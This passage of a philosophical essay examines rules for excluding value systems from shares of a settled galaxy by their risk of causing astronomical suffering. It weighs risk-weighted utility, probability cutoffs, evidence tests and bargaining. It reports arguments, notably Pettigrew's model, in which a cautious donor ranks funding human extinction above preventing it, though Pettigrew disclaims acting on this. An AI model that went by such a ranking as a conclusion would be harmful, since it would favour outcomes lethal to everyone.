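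Crisp's argument is about a single hour of severe torture. Some people think no amount of pleasure, however long it lasted, could make up for such an hour. Crisp finds this view as reasonable as its opposite, and he says the same about whether friendship, knowledge and art could make up for it.

One objection uses a series of hours that starts with the pain of a hangnail and ends with torture, each hour very slightly worse than the one before. If enough pleasure can make up for the first hour but not the last, a tiny increase in pain somewhere in between must make an enormous moral difference. Crisp compares this to baldness. We can know that one man is bald and another isn't without knowing how many hairs mark the boundary.

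Another objection is that if the hour of torture were divided into 3,600 separate seconds and spread across a very long and happy life, it would seem silly to choose death to avoid an occasional twinge. Crisp answers that people who say this may be underrating the total. He adds that torture involves dread, humiliation and despair as well as pain, and that we can't grasp how bad these are by considering one second at a time.

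Most people who judge such cases have never been tortured. Even people who have suffered terribly may not remember what it was like. Crisp quotes the writer Harriet Martineau, who was in excruciating pain from a tumour and couldn't recall the sensation once it had passed. He suspects that torture victims would be more likely than others to accept the pessimistic view, but he presents no survey of them.

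A judge who agrees with Crisp's pessimist doesn't need astronomical suffering to exclude nearly every value system. A galaxy with a large population would almost certainly contain an hour of torture at some point in billions of years, so the judge wouldn't have to consider remote possibilities.

But if pessimism is reasonable without being required, it is also reasonable to disagree with it. Crisp even allows that the opposite view, that some experience is so good that it outweighs any amount of suffering, may be just as reasonable. A judge who wants other people to accept being excluded would need a stronger argument.

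*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) defends agnosticism. It discusses estimates of the value of humanity's survival that assume lives will stay good, on average, for between 100 million and 10 billion years. Yet one long study found that the accuracy of experts' political forecasts fell towards chance about five years ahead. The paper argues that if we know nothing about such a distant future, we should consider good and bad outcomes equally likely, so that future has an expected value of zero.

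A judge who gives suffering extra weight would then prefer an empty future. If she counts suffering double, for example, an even chance of +1 or −1 is worth −0.5 to her. But if she knows nothing about the distant future, she also doesn't know whether a galaxy she leaves empty will stay empty.

### Pettigrew's model

A person can also prefer extinction without giving suffering any extra weight. Pettigrew shows how in a model with four possible futures, where one unit of utility is a year of life at an extraordinary level of pleasure. A population of 10 billion lasting a billion years at that level would have 10^19 units. He assumes that the worst pain is as bad as the greatest pleasure is good.

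| Future | Utility | Probability by default |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | about 99 in 100 |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can do nothing, give to the fictional Happy Future Fund, which lowers the chance of extinction, or give to the fictional Quiet End Foundation, which raises it. Each charity changes the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the chances of the other futures rise or fall in proportion.

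Expected utility strongly favors the Happy Future Fund. The long happy future adds 10^14 units to the total and the long miserable one subtracts only 10^12, so the future as a whole is well worth having. The donation adds about a billion units, while using the same money to save a hundred young children from a fatal illness would add only around 7,000 years of life.

Pettigrew then applies Buchak's risk-weighted rule with r(x) = x^1.5, which matches the birdwatcher's moderate caution. She would also accept 72 species for certain over an 80 percent chance of 100, or 4 for certain over a 10 percent chance of 100. The ranking now reverses, with the Quiet End Foundation first, doing nothing second and the Happy Future Fund last.

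The same degree of caution made little difference to systems A, B and C, because each was certain to do well if it avoided disaster. Caution therefore hardly reduced the weight of B's and C's success. In Pettigrew's model, the long happy future is very unlikely. Caution reduces its weight from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, but raises the weight of the long miserable future only from 1 in 10 million to 1.5 in 10 million. So the reversal comes mainly from giving less weight to the long happy future. If that future had a probability of 1 in 30,000, with the other assumptions unchanged, the same cautious donor would give to the Happy Future Fund.

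The reversal also requires some caution. With these figures it happens at an exponent of about 1.41, at which a person considers 38 species for certain as good as an even chance of 100 or none. Someone who maximises expected value can reach the same ranking by weighting misery slightly more than 100 times as heavily as happiness, if she ignores any suffering in the middling future.

### Objections that Pettigrew considers

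Pettigrew finds that the Quiet End Foundation ranks above the Happy Future Fund at any default chance of extinction, for exponents of 1.5 or more. The ranking also holds if the donation has a larger or smaller effect. If including animals and artificial minds multiplies every utility by the same factor, the ranking stays the same. If it makes good long futures better and bad ones worse but leaves early extinction unchanged, the Quiet End Foundation's lead grows.

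Art and science could make more difference, because a happy future might contain great achievements while a miserable one has no equally bad counterpart to them. At an exponent of 1.5, these achievements would change the ranking only if they made the long happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable. At 1.6, even making it eight times as valuable would not be enough.

Some people think humanity's survival is valuable in itself, or that we owe it to earlier generations who sacrificed for the future to keep humanity going. Pettigrew answers that people want humanity to survive only if things go reasonably well. Earlier generations presumably felt the same, so a billion years of misery would frustrate their hopes too.

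Another objection is that a rule like this can override what everyone affected wants. Suppose a coin toss will give somebody either 12 units or −8. Ann doesn't mind risk and wants the gamble, while Bob is cautious and doesn't. Both are happy for Ann to take it. But if Bob takes it instead, Ann gets one unit for certain, so total welfare is one unit higher whichever way the coin lands. A rule based only on totals would therefore give Bob the gamble against both their wishes. Pettigrew replies that any plausible way of maximising total welfare has this result, including the one that longtermists already use.

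The model is less robust if the charities can also make a surviving civilisation better. The Happy Future Fund soon overtakes its rival at an exponent of 1.5, but at an exponent of 2 it can still lose even if both charities greatly improve the future.

Pettigrew presents this as a challenge to longtermists, who usually argue from expected utility. He says he doesn't know what conclusion to draw, and he hopes nobody will change their donations because of his argument. He wants people to think more carefully about how attitudes to risk should affect moral decisions.

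### Reducing the risk directly

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that even a very cautious person shouldn't aim at extinction. If she fears a long, miserable future, she can work against its causes, such as permanent totalitarianism, war and the mistreatment of animals. For the same reduction in the risk of a miserable future, it is better to raise the chance of a middling or happy future than the chance of extinction, whatever her attitude to risk, because she would prefer either future to extinction.

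Pettigrew's figures make the direct approach look even better. When the Quiet End Foundation raises the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, nearly all of that probability comes from the middling future, and the chance of the long miserable future falls by only about 1 in a trillion. Direct work would only have to reduce the chance of the long miserable future by the same amount to be the better choice.

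A pessimist might answer that the causes of misery are hard to remove permanently and could return at any time in a billion years. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply that an attempt to bring about extinction could strengthen those causes, since it might fail and leave people in a poorer, more hostile world. In Pettigrew's model, the attempt would lose its benefit if it also raised the chance of the long miserable future by one in a trillion. That future would then be as likely as before, and the good futures would be less likely.

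Fear of risk and concern about suffering can lead to opposite choices. Suppose there are two inhabited planets, with a 30 percent chance that both become dystopias and a 70 percent chance that both become utopias. A dystopia is worth −100, a utopia 100 and an empty planet 0. With the risk function r(x) = x², the gamble on one planet has a risk-weighted value of −2, so a cautious person would prefer an empty planet.

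Humanity can end now, or wait and see whether it can prevent a civilisation from arising on the other planet. It has an even chance of being able to, so waiting halves the chance of a dystopia there, from 30 to 15 percent, and someone who wanted to prevent suffering would wait. But the risk-weighted value of waiting is −15.5, compared with −2 for ending now, because the new middle outcome takes more weight from the utopia than from the dystopia. A cautious person who considers the gamble unacceptable would therefore still refuse a chance to prevent the same gamble on the other planet.

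### Whether an empty galaxy would stay empty

The judge has assumed that an unused share is certain to be worth 0, but others could use it later. Knutsson points out that if all sentient beings on Earth died out, new ones might evolve there, and their civilisation might eventually settle space. Aliens might also settle regions that humans had not settled.

Tomasik calculates when this would make human settlement the lesser evil. Suppose that settlement guided by human values would cause half as much suffering as settlement by aliens, so that the first is worth −0.5 and the second −1. If there is a 50 percent chance that uncompassionate forces take over the human project and make it as bad as the alien one, its expected value is

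0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.75.

If humans stay on Earth and aliens come with probability P, the expected value is −P. Human settlement is therefore better only if P is above 75 percent. Tomasik finds it hard to be that confident that aliens will come, because we know so little about why we haven't seen any. He also isn't sure that humans would be kinder than aliens, since minds designed by humans might be more capable of the kinds of suffering we recognise.

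The same reasoning changes the exclusion threshold. Let e be the chance that somebody else takes an unused share and causes astronomical suffering with it, and assume they would otherwise do nothing that the judge values. The unused share is now worth −ewks instead of 0. A value system with probability p of causing astronomical suffering is worse than leaving the share unused if

p > (1 + ewk)/(1 + wk).

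When e is 0, this is the original threshold of 1/(1 + wk). As the weight on suffering grows without limit, the threshold approaches e. Lexical priority therefore excludes only systems that are more dangerous than leaving the share alone, where before it excluded every system with a chance above zero.

The table applies this to the retributive regime A (1 in 5), the ordinary tradition B (1 in 1,000) and the compassionate view C (1 in 100,000).

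| Chance that someone else ruins the unused share | Excluded at wk = 10,000 | Excluded by lexical priority |
|---|---|---|
| None | A and B | A, B and C |
| 1 in 10,000 | A and B | A and B |
| 1 in 500 | A | A |
| 1 in 4 | None | None |

In the second row, C is safer than an empty galaxy even for someone who puts preventing astronomical suffering before everything else. In the last row, even A is safer than leaving the share unused, though the judge should still prefer to give the share to C. Her view of aliens and future civilisations could therefore matter as much as her view of the people she is judging.

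The change is more abrupt under strict maximin. If there is any chance that somebody will turn the unused galaxy into a place of torment, all the options tie again, and maximin excludes nobody. In Pettigrew's model, a donation to the Quiet End Foundation already leaves some chance of a long miserable future, so maximin ranks his three options equally, even though a moderately cautious donor prefers extinction.

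### Enforcing exclusion

The judge can't exclude everyone and also guarantee that the galaxy stays empty. If the judge tried to make e zero by having someone guard the galaxy, the guards would have to be able to keep everyone else out for as long as it had anything worth taking. They would then control its resources, which is what it means to have a share.

If she appoints no guards, she has to accept whoever arrives next. But guards' values could drift, or somebody could capture their organisation. If their task is to prevent suffering everywhere, an error could also reverse that goal and make them cause suffering instead. They would be more powerful than any of the groups they were keeping out, because they would have to guard every galaxy within reach.

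Enforcement could also cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. Knutsson describes conflict as perhaps the most prominent risk factor for astronomical suffering, and he thinks ideas that favour revenge and carrying out threats probably add to the danger. People who had lost any claim to the future would have a motive for revenge, and less to lose from a fight than people who still had a share. They could threaten to cause suffering, which would be the obvious way to frighten a judge who cares about suffering above all.

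The danger grows with the number of groups she excludes. Suppose each exclusion has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a conflict that leads to astronomical suffering, and that these chances are independent. If she excludes only the regime, she adds a 1 in 10,000 risk and removes a 1 in 5 risk, which is clearly worthwhile. If she excludes a thousand groups, the combined risk of conflict is almost 10 percent. That may be acceptable if each group is as dangerous as A, but not if each has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster, because excluding them all would then remove a risk of only about 1 percent.

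These figures are invented, and real conflicts wouldn't be independent. The excluded groups might form an alliance, or most might submit once a few had lost. Still, a rule that bars nearly everyone would have hardly any supporters left to enforce it, unlike a rule against a handful of torturers, which nearly everyone else could support.

### Cooperating with those who want to settle space

Tomasik thinks settling space would probably increase suffering, but he opposes fighting the people who want to do it. He expects somebody to keep developing the technology whatever its critics do. He also expects those who continue to be people who strongly want to settle space, and to end up with most of the world's power.

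He recommends a bargain in which people worried about suffering let others pursue their ambitions in space. In return, the settlers would take stronger precautions against suffering, such as not spreading wild animals to other planets and not running simulations that contain pain. The bargain trades a tiny chance of complete success for a better chance of partial success. For example, a 1 in 10 chance of preventing a tenth of future suffering prevents ten times as much in expectation as a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing all of it.

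Tomasik also compares the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better in any single round by betraying the other, but both do better over time if they cooperate. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments, the most successful strategies never betrayed first. Tomasik concludes that people who want to reduce suffering shouldn't be the first to betray those who want to settle space, but could stop cooperating for a while if the other side ignored their concerns.

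He also worries that a confrontational campaign could make people associate reducing suffering, which nearly everyone already wants, with extremism. He considers cooperation arguably the only approach that would do more good than harm. Cooperation would also help if he is wrong about space settlement, which he thinks has about a 30 percent chance of preventing more suffering than it causes.

Such a bargain could make a disaster much less likely, which gives a judge who weighs probabilities good reason to accept it. Under strict maximin, however, it has no benefit unless it makes the worst outcome impossible.

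## Rules that would exclude fewer value systems

Maximin and lexical priority exclude the compassionate view C along with the retributive regime A because both rules are sensitive to any nonzero chance of disaster. A judge who wants to exclude A but admit most other systems could tolerate some small risk of disaster, or she could consider something else, such as each system's goals or how its members behave. Most rules of either kind come from work on other problems, including chemical safety and puzzles about gambling, so applying them to value systems is a reconstruction.

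### Ignoring small probabilities

The simplest change is to treat any probability below a cutoff as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in the early eighteenth century. *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (Monton 2019) argues that we should ignore very small probabilities however much is at stake. The philosopher Nicholas Smith makes the weaker claim that we may ignore them but don't have to.

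If the judge sets the cutoff at 1 in 10,000, C passes under both maximin and lexical priority, because its chance of causing astronomical suffering is 1 in 100,000. A and the ordinary tradition B still fail, because their chances are 1 in 5 and 1 in 1,000, respectively. To admit B, she would need a cutoff above 1 in 1,000.

Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, collects some of the cutoffs that people have proposed.

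| Proposed by | Cutoff | Basis | Who passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | The chance that a man of 56 dies within a day | C |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | How much likelier a man of 47 is to die within a day than a man of 37 | No one |
| Monton | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | Fifty tails in a row with a fair coin | No one |

Buffon based his cutoff on the idea that sensible people of 56 don't worry about dying today. Monton thinks each person can choose their own cutoff, within reason. That may be fine for private gambles, but here the choice between two eighteenth-century cutoffs determines whether C gets a galaxy.

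Habits of ignoring small risks also concern a single death. In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) argue that nobody can call a risk negligible without knowing how many people it affects. A one-in-a-trillion lifetime risk of death would kill about 100 million people in a population of 10^20.

B could also be allowed if its risk were described differently. Suppose its 1 in 1,000 risk consists of twenty separate routes to disaster, each with a chance of 1 in 20,000. A judge who considers the routes one by one ignores them all. Kosonen discusses a possible fix, which is to count equally good or bad outcomes as the same outcome. The twenty routes then count as one outcome with a chance of 1 in 1,000, and B is excluded. But if each route leads to a slightly different amount of suffering, they count as separate outcomes again.

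Beckstead and Thomas (*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, 2023) consider the usual version of the rule fatally flawed. They formulate a better one, tail discounting, but don't endorse it either. Suppose B's twenty routes lead to twenty hells, each a little worse than the last. The judge starts with the worst and ignores an outcome only if the chance of something that bad or worse is below the cutoff. The worst hell has a chance of 1 in 20,000, so she ignores it. The chance of getting one of the two worst is 1 in 10,000, which is not below the cutoff, so she counts the second-worst hell and the other eighteen. B fails however she divides the routes. But the rule is a strange one for someone who turned to worst-case reasoning because she feared the worst, since it makes her ignore the worst hell except to break ties.

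Another version ignores unlikely states of the world instead of unlikely outcomes. Kosonen shows that this version can leave someone without a best option. Suppose a machine picks a number from 1 to 100, and the cutoff is 2 percent. A red ticket pays $1,000 on 1 or 2 and otherwise nothing. A green ticket always pays $10. A blue ticket pays $1,000 on 1 and otherwise $1.

- Red beats green, because a 2 percent chance of $1,000 is just large enough to count.
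- Green beats blue, because blue's 1 percent chance of $1,000 is too small to count.
- Blue beats red. The two tickets pay the same on 1 but different amounts on 2, so these numbers are now separate states with a chance of 1 percent each. On every other number, blue pays $1 and red pays nothing.

A judge who compared three value systems in this way could also go round in a circle.

None of these refinements helps if the risk is spread across different systems. Suppose a thousand independent systems each have a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing astronomical suffering. Taken one at a time, they all pass. But the chance that at least one of them causes it is

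1 − (1 − 1/20,000)^1,000,

or about 5 percent, which is nearly five hundred times the cutoff.

Lundgren and Stefánsson think cases like this leave no good way to apply the rule. If each town decides for itself whether a risk is negligible, every town may accept it even though somebody in the country is almost certain to die. If one body decides for everyone, it has to consider the whole population over time, including risks that others will add later, which nobody can predict. A judge who applied the 1 in 10,000 cutoff to all her decisions together could admit only two of the thousand systems. Even if all thousand were as safe as C, she could admit only ten.

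Risk analysts have defended the rule against this argument. Aven and Seif, for example, consider the rule a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice". Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) respond in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* that ignoring small probabilities only when there is good evidence for them would not save the rule. As they had already argued in their first paper, the same problems arise at every level of confidence at which the rule applies, because small risks add up even when each probability is well supported.

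Beckstead and Thomas also show that every way of ranking uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features, and that a version of the problem arises for suffering. Suppose someone is certain to suffer for one year. Each step multiplies the number of years by ten and lowers the probability by a tenth of a percent, which seems to make things worse. After 50,000 steps, the probability is less than 1 in 10^21. If every step does make things worse, and a series of such steps makes things worse overall, then a certain year of suffering is better than this tiny chance of a much longer period.

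The judge adopted a cutoff to avoid conclusions like that. With a cutoff of 1 in 10,000, she rejects step 9,206 of the chain, where the probability first drops below the cutoff. One step earlier, she counted 10^9,205 years of suffering as a terrible risk, but now she gives no weight to ten times as much suffering at almost the same probability. Beckstead and Thomas think that rejecting such a step is, if anything, harder to defend for suffering than for happiness.

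Ignoring a risk also removes the reason to reduce it. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that someone who gives a possibility zero probability will refuse every bet on it. A judge who treats a disaster under C as impossible would therefore spend nothing on a safeguard against it, however cheap. Kosonen describes an asteroid heading for Earth and a large number of defence systems, each with a tiny chance of hitting it. If all of them fired, at least one would probably hit the asteroid, but if every operator ignores their own system's tiny chance, none of them will fire.

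### Asking for evidence

A judge needs a probability to apply a cutoff, and for many stories about how a value system might go wrong, she would have to make one up. She could instead ask whether there is any reason to take the story seriously. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls an argument that relies only on something being possible a "mere possibility argument". He discusses such arguments about nanotechnology in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, because he thinks people have to examine arguments more carefully when they have little specific knowledge.

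Hansson (2011) proposes a five-step procedure in *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies*. A judge could apply it to the pacifists whose distant descendants might build a hell.

1. She looks for possibilities that point in other directions. The descendants might also prevent somebody else from building a hell.
2. She asks scientists whether they can make the story more specific or refute it.
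3. She applies two symmetry tests. One asks whether the same decision could just as easily have the opposite effect. The other asks whether the feared effect could just as easily result from the alternative.
4. She considers how serious the remaining possibilities are. They deserve more attention if they involve something new, if their effects have no limit in space or time, or if they interfere with complex systems.
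5. She imagines looking back from various futures, and chooses a course of action that she could defend in each of them.

The symmetry tests work like a familiar reply to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that we should believe in God because we would lose little if we were wrong and gain everything if we were right. The reply is that a different god might punish people who believed in Pascal's God, and another might reward honest doubters. If all we know about these gods is that they are possible, they give us no reason to prefer one belief to another. Similarly, if all the judge knows is that the pacifists might build a hell and might prevent one, she has no reason to exclude them.

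A defender of the wager can answer that some gods are more likely than others, and that with an infinite reward at stake, even a tiny difference in probability would decide the matter. The judge has the same problem if she gives lexical priority to preventing astronomical suffering. If she thinks the pacifists are more likely to build a hell than to prevent one, by even one chance in a trillion, she has to exclude them. The symmetry tests help her only if she treats nearly equal probabilities as equal, or if she gives suffering a large but finite weight, so that a tiny difference in probability usually makes only a small difference to the total.

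She also has to apply the same standard to every story. The philosopher Eric Sampson argues that the eternal damnation of billions of people, which Christians and Muslims have warned of for centuries, would be at least as bad as the catastrophes secular longtermists work on, and at least as probable as some of them. He concludes that they should either make preventing it a priority or stop worrying about other risks that are no more likely. A judge who excludes the pacifists because of an imagined hell therefore has to explain why she doesn't consider the hell of the major religions. She might reply that religions disagree about who goes to hell, so the possibilities give reasons for conflicting choices, but then she has to let the pacifists use the same defence.

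Asking for evidence would still exclude A, because torturing people is one of its open aims. It would help C less than one might expect, because programmers have accidentally reversed an AI's goal before, which makes a near miss more than a bare possibility. The result for B depends on where its risk comes from. Suppose half of the 1 in 1,000 comes from well-documented dangers, such as an economy that produces suffering as a by-product, and the other half from bare possibilities that cancel out. B's risk is then 1 in 2,000, and B fails only if wk is above 1,999, rather than 999. B would now pass for a judge whose wk is 1,500, but still fail for one whose wk is 10,000.

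Hansson's fourth step should also make the judge hesitate before dismissing too much. Settling a galaxy would be new, its effects would have no obvious limit in space or time, and it would involve some of the most complex systems ever built. By these criteria, even poorly supported stories about it deserve consideration. But *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic* argues that speculative scenarios can do harm by diverting attention from more urgent problems. For example, a judge who spends years studying the pacifists' hell may overlook suffering in the pacifists' factories.

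Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* describes a related proposal, knowledge-based discounting, in which the judge first sets aside whatever she knows won't happen and then maximises expected utility. Perhaps she knows that the pacifists won't build a hell, the way she knows her neighbour won't burn down the street.

But new evidence can take such knowledge away. In an example from Kosonen's thesis, you hold a lottery ticket that pays a modest prize if you guess at least five of the seven numbers. Later, you can exchange it for one that pays a huge prize only if you guess all seven. Today you know the second ticket won't win, so you consider it worthless. If you learn that you have five numbers right, you will no longer know this, and you will want to exchange. So today you would pay to stop yourself from exchanging later, although you could refuse the exchange for free. Similarly, a judge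 who knows the pacifists are harmless might pay today to prevent herself from reconsidering their share.

### Lexical priority above a threshold

The judge could also keep lexical priority but apply it only when the chance of disaster is above a threshold. Below the threshold, she would weigh good against bad in the usual way, so small risks would still count. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, she rejects A and B no matter how much good they might do. C's risk is below the threshold, so she weighs it in the usual way, and C passes if wk is below 99,999.

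The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith raise a difficulty for rules like this, as does Huemer. In Jackson and Smith's example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can save them only by shooting him. He may be a murderer, or he may have no idea what he is doing. Suppose you may shoot him if the chance that he is innocent is below 5 percent. You put it at 4 percent, so you may shoot. On another mountain, a second skier threatens ten other people, and the chance that he is innocent is also 4 percent, so you may shoot him too. But if you shoot both, the chance that you kill at least one innocent person is nearly 8 percent, so the same rule forbids you to shoot both.

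The judge would have the same trouble with two value systems that each have a 6 in 100,000 chance of disaster. She may admit either one, but admitting both would raise the risk to almost 12 in 100,000, above the threshold. So whichever applies first gets a galaxy, and the other gets nothing. Two judges deciding separately would have admitted both.

She could reply that this isn't unusual, since you may donate either of your kidneys but not both. But donating one kidney makes donating the other far more dangerous. If the two value systems are independent, admitting one doesn't make the other any more dangerous.

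Another reply is that the threshold protects individuals, and each person can object only to the risk he faces. Shooting one skier doesn't make the other any likelier to be an innocent victim, so you may shoot both. Similarly, the people who might suffer under one value system would mostly be different from those who might suffer under another, so the judge could admit both. But she could admit a thousand more on the same grounds. Kosonen illustrates the problem with someone at a celebration who fires a gun into the air over a crowd. Everybody enjoys a few seconds of excitement, and each person's chance of being hit is negligible, but the falling bullet will probably hit someone.

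The judge might therefore apply the threshold to all her decisions together. This removes the inconsistency, but it limits her to the same handful of systems, which would rule out a civilisation with thousands of cultures.

### Comparing each system with the realistic alternative

Under all these rules, the judge considers how dangerous a system is in itself. She could instead consider what would happen to its share if she excluded the system, and exclude only those that make astronomical suffering more likely than it would otherwise be.

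This has the same effect as the possibility that somebody else might take an unused galaxy. If refusing a system carries a 1 in 500 risk of disaster, B and C pass and only A fails, even under lexical priority.

A system can also make others safer. If B's presence reduced a neighbouring regime's chance of causing disaster from 20 percent to 10 percent, admitting B would lower the total risk to about 10.1 percent. A rule based only on B's own 1 in 1,000 risk would exclude B despite this reduction.

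It is hard to say what the realistic alternative is. If the judge could give the galaxy to C, then giving it to B would multiply the risk by a hundred, so only the safest system would ever pass. She could avoid this by counting only the options she actually has, but then the number of systems she excludes would depend on her power. A ruler of the universe who put avoiding disaster first would exclude every candidate except the safest. An ordinary citizen, who can hardly influence who gets a galaxy, would have little reason to object to any of them.

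A candidate's power also affects whether it is admitted. Suppose A threatens to attack its neighbours if it gets nothing, which would raise the chance of astronomical suffering to 1 in 4. Admitting A now looks safer than refusing, so A passes because it made a threat. The judge could instead compare admitting A with what would have happened if nobody had made any threats. She would then refuse A and have to accept the 1 in 4 chance. A reputation for ignoring threats might discourage future ones, but a judge who has to minimise the chance of disaster in each decision couldn't ignore a threat when giving in was safer.

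In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik argues that what each side gets from a compromise should roughly match its chance of winning an all-out fight. A well-armed regime would then get more than a gentle tradition with no army. He recognises that the rule conflicts with most people's ideas of fairness, but he sees no way to avoid this.

### Excluding only those who aim at suffering

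People who reject A usually do so because of its goals, not because they have estimated its risk. The judge could likewise exclude any value system that treats extreme suffering as a goal or permits using it as a means. This rule would exclude A and allow B and C, whatever their probabilities and however much weight she gives to suffering. It would also allow the paperclip makers and believers in hell who leave punishment to God.

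The obvious objection is that suffering caused by carelessness is just as bad for the victims as suffering caused on purpose, so it is hard to see why it should count for less. The rule would admit an industrial civilisation that has an even chance of filling its galaxy with suffering machines because nobody checks whether they can feel, but exclude a small sect of sadists with only a 1 in 100,000 chance of carrying out its plans.

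The judge could answer that the suffering counts equally, but that aims are good evidence of how bad things would get. People who want others to suffer will look for the most efficient methods, repair anything that breaks, and refuse payment to stop. A careless manufacturer might switch to a painless process if one were available at the same price. This is a sensible reason to fear A more than B, but it doesn't require a separate rule. If a deliberate hell would be a hundred times as bad as an accidental one, the judge can make k a hundred times larger for A, which lowers A's exclusion threshold by a factor of about a hundred.

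Treating aims as evidence also fails for near misses. If an error reversed the goals of an AI that served C, the AI would seek suffering as single-mindedly as a sadist, even though nobody intended it to.

The judge could also say that deliberate harm is a worse wrong than accidental harm, even if the victims suffer equally. Many people agree, but they usually apply this principle to the person who causes the harm. The judge wouldn't inflict or intend any suffering herself, whichever system she admits, so she would need a further principle about helping others to do wrong. For example, most people would blame a shopkeeper more for selling poison to a customer planning a murder than for selling it to a clumsy farmer. But they would also blame him for selling it to the farmer if he knew the farmer would very probably contaminate the village well.

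It is also not always clear what a value system aims at. The survey on eternal punishment found that some people in every country it covered wanted to create a hell. If every tradition with such members counts as aiming at suffering, the rule excludes most of humanity. If a tradition counts only when its official doctrine calls for suffering, one with a cruel majority could avoid exclusion by leaving suffering out of its doctrine.

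A stricter version would also exclude those who knowingly run a serious risk and refuse precautions they could take without great sacrifice. The careless industrial civilisation would fail unless it agreed to check its machines, and B would pass if its members accepted similar conditions.

### Limiting conduct

Once the judge sets conditions, she may not need to exclude many systems. She could give a share to anyone who accepts an enforceable ban on creating extreme suffering, and otherwise leave them free to do what they like.

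If such a ban made every system a hundred times less likely to cause astronomical suffering, A's risk would fall from 1 in 5 to 1 in 500, B's from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000, and C's from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 million. The table shows the expected value of each unit of share under the ban. As before, a system with a negative value is excluded.

| wk | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8 | 0.999 | 0.99999 |
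| 10,000 | −19.0 | 0.9 | 0.999 |
| 1,000,000 | −1,999 | −9.0 | 0.9 |

At 10,000, B now passes, whereas without the ban it was worth −9 per unit. At 1,000,000, B still fails, but C now passes. The ban has almost the same effect as dividing wk by a hundred. It makes no difference under strict maximin or lexical priority if a perfectly safe alternative is available, because a risk of 1 in 100,000 is still more than zero. But B would now pass a cutoff of 1 in 10,000.

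The table probably makes A look better than it is, because a ban that works well on people who never wanted to torture anyone might work badly on people whose main desire is to torture. To pass at 10,000, A would need a ban that prevented about 1,999 of every 2,000 disasters A would otherwise cause.

Tomasik's essay gives an example of how a milder version could work. A robotics company trains its machines with an algorithm that is extremely effective but causes them conscious suffering. Campaigners want to ban it. After a long fight, the legislature lets the company use the algorithm only when it can show an ethics committee a clear need. Much of the suffering stops, and the company keeps the uses it values most. The compromise might fail if the committee's members came from the industry and approved nearly everything.

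Some parties would reject any such deal. Tomasik notes that offering people money to give up something sacred can make them less willing to compromise, although they may accept another sacred value in exchange. He also imagines someone who thinks that the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. If M is all the matter in the reachable universe, half of it would make a brain worth M²/4, while an even chance of getting all of it is worth M²/2, so this person would rather fight than share. Tomasik thinks such people are rare. A's leaders might refuse simply because the ban forbids what they most want to do.

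Whoever enforces the ban could also become a danger, like the guards of an empty galaxy. Suppose the enforcers have a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming tyrants who use the galaxies they police for torture. B's total risk is then about 11 in 100,000, and at a wk of 10,000 its expected value falls from 0.9 to about −0.1. B would narrowly fail, even though the ban would still have removed most of the risk. B would pass only if the enforcers' risk were below about 1 in 11,000.

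Distance makes enforcement harder still. Tomasik considers a congress for the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies about 110 million light-years across. Representatives, sent as digital copies by radio, would take up to 55 million years to reach the centre, and their decisions would take up to another 55 million to travel back. A trillion years would allow roughly 10,000 such rounds, but a hell near the edge could run for 110 million years after it was first reported before an order to stop arrived. Nothing would prevent the local rulers from destroying the inspectors either.

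The Milky Way would be easier to govern because it is only about 100,000 light-years across. For larger regions, Tomasik suggests giving every galaxy a proportionate mix of factions, so that each faction has enough power to watch the others. The judge would then have enforcers in every galaxy, including people who share C's concern about suffering. But A's supporters would also live within reach of everybody they wanted to punish. If one faction wiped out the others in a distant galaxy, the rest of the supercluster might never be able to confirm it.

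Tomasik thinks the easiest time to agree would be before the first self-replicating probes leave. The parties could either divide up the regions in advance or send the same compromise everywhere, which would stop anyone from cheating by settling more than their share. The agreement would then have to survive billions of years of changing values, and he thinks the values of galaxies out of contact with one another might inevitably diverge and eventually lead to conflict.

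## Whether the result refutes the method

Milder rules have their own problems, so the judge needs a good reason to replace maximin or lexical priority with one of them. The obvious reason is that a method that excludes nearly every value system, including her own, must be wrong somewhere. This is a reductio ad absurdum, an argument that a claim is false because it leads to an absurd conclusion.

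If the derivation relies on several claims, a reductio shows only that at least one of them is false, not which one. It also has no force against someone who doesn't find the conclusion absurd.

### Four claims that could be false

Suppose the judge uses suffering-weighted expected value with wk at 10,000, and puts the ordinary tradition B's chance of causing astronomical suffering at 1 in 1,000. Each unit of share given to B is then worth −9, so she has to exclude B. If she is sure that B should have a share, she must reject at least one of the decision rule, the weight on suffering, the probability, or the practice of judging whole value systems by a rule for choosing acts.

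The judge could keep her values and change her attitude to risk. In Buchak's theory, B would barely pass if she raised probabilities to the power of 0.1. But a birdwatcher with that attitude would choose an even chance of seeing 100 new species or none over seeing 93 for certain. B would also pass if the judge ignored every chance of 1 in 1,000 or less, but few people would board a plane with a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing.

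If she changes the weight by lowering wk below 999, she has to agree that 999 flourishing galaxies more than make up for one galaxy of torment. Many people would accept that, but not someone who thinks one person's happiness can't compensate for another's agony.

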